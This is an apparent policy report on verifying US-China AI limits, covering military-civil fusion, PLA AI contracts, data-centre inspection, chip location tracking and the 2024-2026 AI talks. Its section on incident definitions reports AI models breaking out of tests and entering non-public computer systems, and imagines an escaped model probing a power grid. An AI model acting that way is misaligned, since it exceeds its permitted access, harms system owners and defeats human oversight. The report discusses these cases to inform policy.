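China's AI companies, which publish much of their work, are not fully separate from its armed forces, which publish almost none. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government tries to make civilian technology, companies and universities serve the armed forces, and vice versa. The same data centre, model or laboratory can therefore be used for both civilian and military work. Inspectors checking a limit on military AI would need to enter civilian sites, and a limit on civilian AI alone would allow the armed forces to continue their own AI work.

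### A policy that lost its name

The idea behind military-civil fusion predates Xi Jinping. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to defence policy, with more emphasis on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces this history.

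In January 2017 the Politburo put Xi in charge of a new central commission to run military-civil fusion (China Daily, 2017). That October Xi told a Party congress that China needed deeper fusion and an "integrated national strategic system", which War on the Rocks explains as mobilising all the resources of state and society.

The Chinese government at first promoted military-civil fusion openly, issuing plans, holding trade fairs and encouraging scholars to write about it. According to Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023), the authorities censored the term in 2019, after Western governments came to see fusion as a serious threat. Defense One's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) found that the term had nearly disappeared from official documents even as the government extended the policy. The Wire China (2024) identified 18 companies with a state military-civil fusion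 fund among their investors that had deleted "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name in their accounts or replaced the words with asterisks.

Cheung thinks "national strategic integration", his shorthand for Xi's phrase, is a more ambitious successor to fusion. The old commission still oversees it, probably alongside a science and technology commission created in March 2023. Major state media and the defence ministry's website mentioned Xi's phrase fewer than 20 times a year until 2021, then 127 times in the first nine months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unclear why use of the old term declined.

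If Cheung is right, the episode supports the Chinese complaint that openness invites pressure, because Beijing explained a policy in public and foreign governments used the explanation against it. But dropping the name has probably made the policy look more sinister, and it has not stopped outsiders from tracking it. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 calls for shared civilian and military standards and a "green channel" to move new civilian technology into military use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

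### What the army bought

The best public evidence on AI comes from the army's purchasing notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices listed 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Stated value | Average contract |
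|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

(The number of state-owned companies' contracts is an estimate from their average value and the share of notices that give no price.)

Private companies won nearly half the contracts but only about a quarter of the stated value. Research institutions outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the seven universities closest to the defence industry won another 224 contracts, about one in seven. Most of these institutions are civilian universities. Tsinghua, where Wu, Xiao and Sun work, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rates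 as a low risk for military ties, won five.

A private company is not necessarily a civilian one, however. Xi'an Lyncon, which won three contracts, advertises military drones that fly in swarms. Sichuan Tengden, founded by a former designer of fighter aircraft, has sold the army a complete combat drone. An inspector could easily recognise the work of new arms makers like these as military. iFlytek Digital is harder to classify. It won 20 contracts, more than any other private company, and one of them was for speech processing and translation, which civilian customers such as hotel chains might also want.

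The sample leaves out classified contracts, and the notices that give a price total only $535.5 million over two years, a small fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. State-owned companies still dominate major weapons, which the army has usually ordered without open competition, so the private share of all military AI work may well be smaller than in this sample. McFaul and colleagues also can't say whether the fusion policy caused the pattern, because China's private technology companies were growing quickly anyway.

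The army's requests for bids are more revealing than its contract awards. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The army wanted tools for finding American ships and submarines, making deepfakes and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how explicit the requests were and think the army was trying to attract new commercial suppliers.

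Military-civil fusion has made a secretive army somewhat more open, because it has to tell unfamiliar suppliers what it wants to buy. But its procurement requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite any of them individually because they are sensitive.

### Borrowing an open model

In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of army purchasing documents from the previous six months had specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Dozens of documents is a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, and an order does not prove that soldiers use the product. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters did its own review of notices and patents and found army-affiliated bodies seeking and using Huawei's AI chips, but it could not verify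 all of Jamestown's documents.

A senior designer at the state-owned institute behind two of China's naval fighters said that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Researchers at the army's National University of Defense Technology recommended DeepSeek's models for electronic warfare. Others warned that a DeepSeek model sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments and that publicly available code could help an enemy tamper with the system.

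None of this required DeepSeek's help, so an inspector who searched its offices and interviewed its engineers might learn nothing about what the army had done with the company's models. Foreign governments can test the same models, but they cannot see the military data the army adds afterwards.

### An inspector in a data centre

Suppose a treaty lets an inspector into a commercial data centre that rents computing power to hundreds of customers. The operator declares 10,000 AI chips. The inspector counts them, checks a sample of serial numbers and confirms the figure.

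Over 90 days, those chips can supply at most 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 90). A customer who rented about 1,230 of them, or 12%, for the whole period could match the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3. The electricity meter would show that the chips were in use, but neither it nor the chip count would show whether the customer was designing medicines or training drones to find ships.

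The inspector could get a customer's name from the operator's bills, but it might not be the name of the real user. Costello, a former White House cyber official now at the data company WireScreen, found that Chinese military buyers increasingly obtained advanced computing through middlemen, shell companies and firms that rent it out. Even the right name might not show whether the work is military, because a company like iFlytek Digital could be training a translation system for tourists, for intelligence officers or for both. The inspector could ask to read the code and the data, but doing this for the whole building would expose every other customer's secrets. The code might not reveal its purpose either, since software that counts lorries in satellite pictures looks much the same whether an insurer or an artillery unit ordered it. Someone can also carry the weights to a military base on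 a portable drive once training ends.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude from this kind of difficulty that AI cannot be verified at all. One model, they point out, can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They rule out inspections and ceilings for chip time and electricity as well as for weights and engineering talent. (By their own account Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

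Dodge and Hochberg are right about weights and talent, but they go too far on chips. The inspector in the example could not tell who had trained what, but did establish that the building had supplied no more than 21.6 million chip-hours. Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to enforce strict export controls, including on chips already abroad, which would require officials to find out where those chips are. If officials can do that to deny China chips, inspectors could do some of the same work under a treaty.

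### Is the problem peculiar to China?

The American armed forces also buy AI from commercial companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes China's policy as partly an imitation of American practice, and McFaul and colleagues note that officials under Hu studied how the United States and other countries combined military and civilian work. A Chinese inspector looking at the chips in a Virginia data centre would be just as unable to tell whose task they had run.

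Dodge and Hochberg would answer that a more important difference is that American companies have to obey a treaty once it is law, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that Chinese companies do not. An American violation does seem more likely to come out, through a court case, a journalist or an angry employee. This is a good reason for the United States to want stronger checks on China than China needs on it, although Beijing would be very unlikely to accept unequal checks. It does not make inspecting data centres in China any different from inspecting them in the United States.

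Another reply is that fusion works much less well than its critics fear. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang takes the new "green channels" as a sign of failure, since a government would not need special routes if the ordinary ones worked. The army's newspaper complained in 2019 that progress had slowed or stalled in some regions, and many civilian companies still cannot get into the defence supply chain. Suppliers need security clearance for classified work, and state-owned companies keep much of their protection from competition. The military writers Bresnick studied also complained of badly managed data, which outside companies cannot easily fix. Some of the other obstacles they described, however, also affect the American armed forces.

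This is probably a fair picture of fusion as a whole, but it may be going out of date for AI. In the contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied, private companies won 61% of their recorded bids and state-owned companies won 63%. (The notices list only the three best bids, so the true rates are lower.) Open-weight models also avoid many of the obstacles, because an army engineer can download one without finding a supplier. Even a clumsy policy creates the problem for inspectors, who would have to show that a site had not done military work, and knowing that such work was rare would not help them much.

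Chemical plants can also serve both civilian and military purposes, and China lets inspectors into them. But chemical production leaves residues and drums that inspectors can sample and measure, while a data centre's operators can switch from one task to another in seconds and delete the traces of the first. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans chemical weapons, whereas no government proposes to ban all military AI, so an inspector who proved that the army had rented half a data centre to translate radio messages would have found nothing illegal.

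### Limiting the input or the use

Negotiators could try to avoid having to determine whose task a chip is running. They might limit an input such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), whatever its purpose, or prohibit a few particular uses.

A limit on compute would apply to military and civilian users alike, so military-civil fusion would matter much less. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick make a version of this argument for limiting China alone, citing army purchasing documents as evidence for restricting American chips. Under a shared limit, inspectors would need to count chips and check how many worked together on one job, but not what the job was. Such a limit would also hold back medical research as much as weapons.

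A ceiling on computing would miss small military projects. Suppose that adapting an open-weight model to pick out ships takes 10,000 chip-hours. That is less than 0.05% of what the data centre in the example can supply in 90 days, too little for any plausible ceiling to catch. Most of the army projects that the CSET researchers found must have been of roughly this kind, since $170,000 is far too little to train one of the world's best models. A count of chips inside China would also leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Zhao.

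Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons, which is a limit on how AI is used. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this agreement the most significant result of otherwise modest talks and suggest official discussions on other military uses of AI. Probasco and colleagues doubt that the two governments will make binding commitments about software that advises commanders, but think they might agree on minimum technical standards.

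Limits on use leave commercial data centres alone. They prohibit only what both sides fear, and neither has to give up growth or reveal its companies' secrets. But they don't restrict what either country can build, and they would do nothing about a dangerous model that escaped from a civilian laboratory. They are also the hardest limits to check, since inspectors would need access to military networks.

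A limit on compute would also require inspectors to have access to military sites. Both armies would surely ask for their data centres to be exempt, but a government could then move its largest training runs onto a base. Under military-civil fusion, the engineers who went with them might well come from a civilian company.

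## Chip tracking and control of computing power

Any limit on compute would require inspectors to know where the chips are. Chinese officials first encountered chip tracking as a proposal from American lawmakers, who want to use it to keep the best chips out of China rather than to verify a limit. China's response is the best available evidence of how Beijing treats a verification tool when another country proposes it as a control on China.

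### Why compute attracts proposals

Chips are easier to track than model weights, which people can copy in minutes, or training methods, which they can carry in their heads. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. With so few plants, governments could realistically keep a registry of every advanced chip from the day it leaves the factory. But the registry would go out of date as owners resold their chips, so most proposals add location verification, a technical check on where a chip is.

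### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including checks on what a chip is computing, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

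The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new text, which gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it accept periodic on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. That worry is fair, and the audit option also means the Act might never require a chip to report anything.

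The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress had not yet published the final text. The Trump administration was less keen on new rules. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

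### Measuring distance by delay

The cheapest way to locate a chip is to time how long it takes to reply to a message. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a network of trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The server then checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and the time taken, which limits how far away the chip can be.

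Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives *t* seconds after the question, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip's distance *d* is at most:

*d* = 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2 km

A chip that replies to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km from it. Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip moved there could not reply in time.

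| Reply time | Farthest distance by fibre | Farthest distance by radio | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 60 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 9,000 km | Yes |

A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look nearer is much harder because no signal can travel faster than light. The main qualification, shown in the radio column, is that radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a careful inspector would use this higher speed and accept a circle 50% wider.

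A slow reply does not prove that a chip is in China. Internet traffic often takes roundabout routes or waits in queues, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. Inspectors can combine measurements from several servers and compare them with past delays from known places. But this gives only an estimate, not a physical limit, and a smuggler with a private fibre line could beat it by replying faster than ordinary traffic. The method also works badly near a border. A server in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from China, would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out.

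The check also has weaknesses unrelated to speed. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements, and that chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot reply. The check also works only if the key stays inside the chip and the owner cannot remove the software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that Nvidia's H100 chips are secure enough against owners who reinstall older software, and suggests that new chips might be needed.

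Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia pass the check, because they are where they should be.

Engineers have built a basic version of chip tracking for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for an industry of this size. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

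### How much smuggling there is

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of his company's AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

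The number of smuggled chips that have reached China is uncertain. The Senate hearing did not establish it, and McGuire (2026) discusses the question for the Council on Foreign Relations in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours location checks, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. In a little over three days, they could supply the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the main stage of V3's training. The group also cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation.

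A criminal case shows why lawmakers want to track chips with more than paperwork and inspections. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and a House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week later (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers when the real ones were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The dummy servers could not have signed a message cryptographically, so a check that required a signature would have exposed them.

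### The summons of July 2025

Chinese officials voiced suspicion of foreign chips before they confronted Nvidia. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign products might contain "backdoors", hidden features that would let a manufacturer control a device or collect data from it. It suggested using domestic chips for the most sensitive posts. The same week, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

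On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. In the notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The summons was meant to protect Chinese users' data, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

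Nvidia denied the charge that evening, saying that its chips had no backdoors and could not be accessed or controlled remotely. The regulator had not described a specific flaw, so the company had little to rebut. Chinese officials were largely repeating what Foster, an American congressman, had said in public. He had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and he planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

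In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the software, which can track processors for American government audits. The requirement shows that the regulator was right about where American policy was heading. It is not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, because Fleet Intelligence came later and customers know about it.

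Security was probably not China's only motive. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after these remarks. If the Chinese government wanted Huawei to grow, it had good reason to discourage purchases of the H20, whether or not the chip was safe.

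The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law, but companies had reason to take it seriously. In 2023 the same regulator opened a security review of the American memory-chip maker Micron. Micron failed within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a cool welcome for Nvidia's chips from a government wary of American control over its chip supply. Officials later steered buyers towards domestic chips.

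Beijing then softened its position when it needed computing power. In January 2026 it allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Officials would hardly have approved a better chip six months later if they had been convinced that Nvidia's chips were spying on their users. Nvidia's answers may have satisfied them, or they may have judged the risk acceptable in commercial data centres but not government ones.

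The Chinese embassy in Washington changed its emphasis in July 2026, as senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, complained of damage to global supply chains and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". His remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) do not mention tracking or backdoors. The other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict chipmaking equipment, which would harm China far more than a location check.

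### What mutual checks would change

The Chinese complaints are about espionage, remote shutdown, one-sided application and the containment of Chinese industry. Some would no longer apply if the United States and China checked each other, published the design and ran it on their own hardware.

Espionage is a reasonable fear when a rival's company makes the chip and writes its software, but response times alone reveal little about a chip inside China. Beijing and Shanghai are both within about 950 km of Seoul, so measuring distance from a server there would not distinguish between them, and a chip's owner could add delay to conceal its location. The greater risk is that software built to answer a foreign server might also have other functions. Publishing the design would let Chinese engineers look for them, though they could not easily confirm that a finished chip matched the design. Making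 the chips in China would largely remove the fear of espionage.

Running the checks on each side's own hardware makes them easier for the owner to trust but harder for the other side. A Chinese manufacturer could put the same secret key in two chips, leave one beside the trusted server and use the other elsewhere. American inspectors would need some way to test the chips, and the Chinese would have the same worry about American ones.

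A chip can prove its location without having a remote shutdown function. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Act avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. These limits are unlikely to reassure Beijing, because the process would be American and Congress could change the law. Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Beijing would not have this objection to Chinese hardware, unless the two governments agreed to a shutdown feature themselves.

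The complaint that the Act is one-sided is correct. It covers chips that leave the United States, so a data centre in Shanghai might have to report to American servers while one in Virginia reported to nobody. The Act meets only one of the five conditions that were present when China accepted chemical inspections, which is that most of the sites are civilian. Mutual checks would immediately meet a second condition, equal rules, and negotiators could add the other three.

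Containment would be the hardest objection to remove, because it concerns the purpose of the checks. A shared system would not end American export controls and could even help enforce them. An honest Chinese declaration of every advanced chip would include the smuggled ones, giving American prosecutors a list. China would probably want an amnesty for those chips, or an end to the controls, before it declared them. A cap on compute could also preserve whatever gap in computing power existed between the two countries when it began.

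Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test methods that could later support international agreements on AI. The controls do offer a chance to test the engineering, but they may also create a political obstacle to such agreements, because the longer Washington uses location checks to deny China chips, the harder it becomes to present those checks as a neutral tool.

### Disagreements among Chinese specialists

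Chinese specialists disagree about how cooperation on AI should begin. Cai Cuihong demanded that exchanges about safety incidents and testing methods be mutual. Applied to chips, that standard would rule out the Chip Security Act but allow a reciprocal check. Xiao Qian would start limited technical cooperation before general trust exists, and this could include joint work on how to locate a chip without revealing anything else.

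Qing Yuan's article in Qiushi proposes beginning with weather warnings and disaster relief, which suggests that chips would come much later, probably among the last subjects, since the article blames export controls for the loss of trust. The Ministry of State Security's advice to use domestic chips in sensitive posts is more cautious still, because it treats foreign hardware as a risk to avoid rather than something negotiation could make safe.

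### The effect of domestic chips

A check built into American chips can cover only those chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and limited the number. Lawfare calculated that the limit would have allowed nearly 900,000, roughly twice the H200-equivalent output expected from Chinese factories that year. If China had bought them all, a check on American chips would have covered about two thirds of its new legal supply. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from weaker chips there.

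Few advanced chips enter China legally, so American tracking can help to find smuggled ones but cannot measure the country's total computing power. Counting chips at the factory also becomes harder when the chips are made in China. While Chinese designers relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, an outsider could in principle have counted their orders, but factories in China would report only to Beijing.

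A ban on Blackwell sales gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, and so does Chinese suspicion of American chips that could send information to Washington. As more companies switch, checks built into American chips will reveal less, and a future agreement will depend more on China ordering its own manufacturers to build checks into their chips. China could do this without fearing an American backdoor.

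## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is still the most specific commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing. AI Safety in China describes the two years after Geneva as a freeze, with no further formal talks on AI risks.

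### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments moved towards resuming talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements.

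The White House may simply have wanted to advertise trade deals. The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda.

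Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals is awkward for China, because a serious effort would restrict the open-weight releases that Chinese companies use to win foreign customers. Beijing might accept such limits on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since it gives misuse as one reason for its draft export rules. It would be much less likely to let Washington decide which models were too dangerous to publish.

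Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about 18.

### Washington, September 2026

The first exchange took place in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the offices of JPMorgan Chase, and the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent explained that he considered it very important that the two leading AI powers were "moving from opaque to more transparency", as quoted by Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

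Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the exchange was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators handled this one. Trade negotiators meet often, and both countries have strong reasons to keep them talking, but using them also makes it easier for either side to treat AI safety as something to exchange for tariff cuts or chips. Looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests that week.

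After the summit, the two governments published nearly identical sentences about what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in these places:

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
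| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has renamed the technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said he and Xi had agreed on the new term. Chinese officials did not adopt it. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, Trump speaks of superintelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence.

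The difference is probably harmless for now, because Trump uses the phrase for AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could claim that the model involved was not superintelligent. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids such arguments by listing chemicals by name.

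The Chinese government also published a longer account of what Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's version, carried by the business news site Yicai, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He suggested that they continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. The White House's text on the dialogue includes no promise to keep AI under human control.

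The summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News reported no major breakthroughs.

### What counts as an incident

In a speech that the Russian news agency Sputnik reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two governments were building a direct channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after a warning.

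Two accidents show why the definition matters. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. It also disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Washington would probably not have had to report either accident to Beijing if the channel covered only threats to the other country's national security, but it would have had to report both if the channel covered any model that breaks out of a test and enters someone else's computers.

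OpenAI made these accidents public, so an official warning would have given China the news sooner but might have added little else. A Chinese company might not disclose a similar accident, or its government might not let it. Washington could therefore learn more from the channel than Beijing, even though the same rules apply to both.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese model escaped during a test and started probing an American power company's network, a call from Beijing within the hour to explain the accident might prevent retaliation, but only if the Americans believed it. They might not, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also have reason to claim it was an accident. The Americans would want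 technical evidence, such as the model's activity logs, which China might consider too sensitive to hand over.

Missile launch notices are easier to rely on than reports of escaped AI models would be. The United States can see a launch with its own satellites, so it knows when China has given no warning or a late one, as in July 2026. People outside a laboratory may never learn that one of its models escaped, so neither government could tell whether the other was reporting every escape.

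China has also refused to use crisis channels when it was angry. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to telephone his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined the call, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. A channel that works only when relations are good would be of little use in the scenario LaRoche fears.

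### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November, before the next summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to Yicai.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Back in Washington the next day, he said more firmly that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules together, according to Sputnik.

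Bessent went further in a television interview on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Xi did agree to this, the agreement was much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

The Chinese record is much shorter. In Xinhua's account, Xi devoted one sentence to AI, saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

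The two versions are compatible, since armed forces that keep AI under human control must presumably involve humans in their decisions. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a computer's target every 36 seconds is involved without necessarily being in control. Xi's phrase is also vaguer than Bessent's, and it doesn't commit China to anything specific about weapons. Bessent may have accurately reported something that Xi said in private and did not want to publish, or he may have turned a general remark into an agreement. Other governments would be unwise to rely on his account until Beijing confirms it.

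Xi's wording changed a little between the two summits. In September Xi said that the two countries "can" continue their dialogue and should prevent AI's misuse. In November he said that they "should" strengthen communication and guard against *anquan* risks. *Anquan* means both safety and security. Misuse comes from people, whereas a safety risk could also come from the AI system itself, so the November wording may reflect more concern about loss of control. It could equally refer to the security of the state. Lonergan points out that China sees AI's dangers partly as a threat to its political system.

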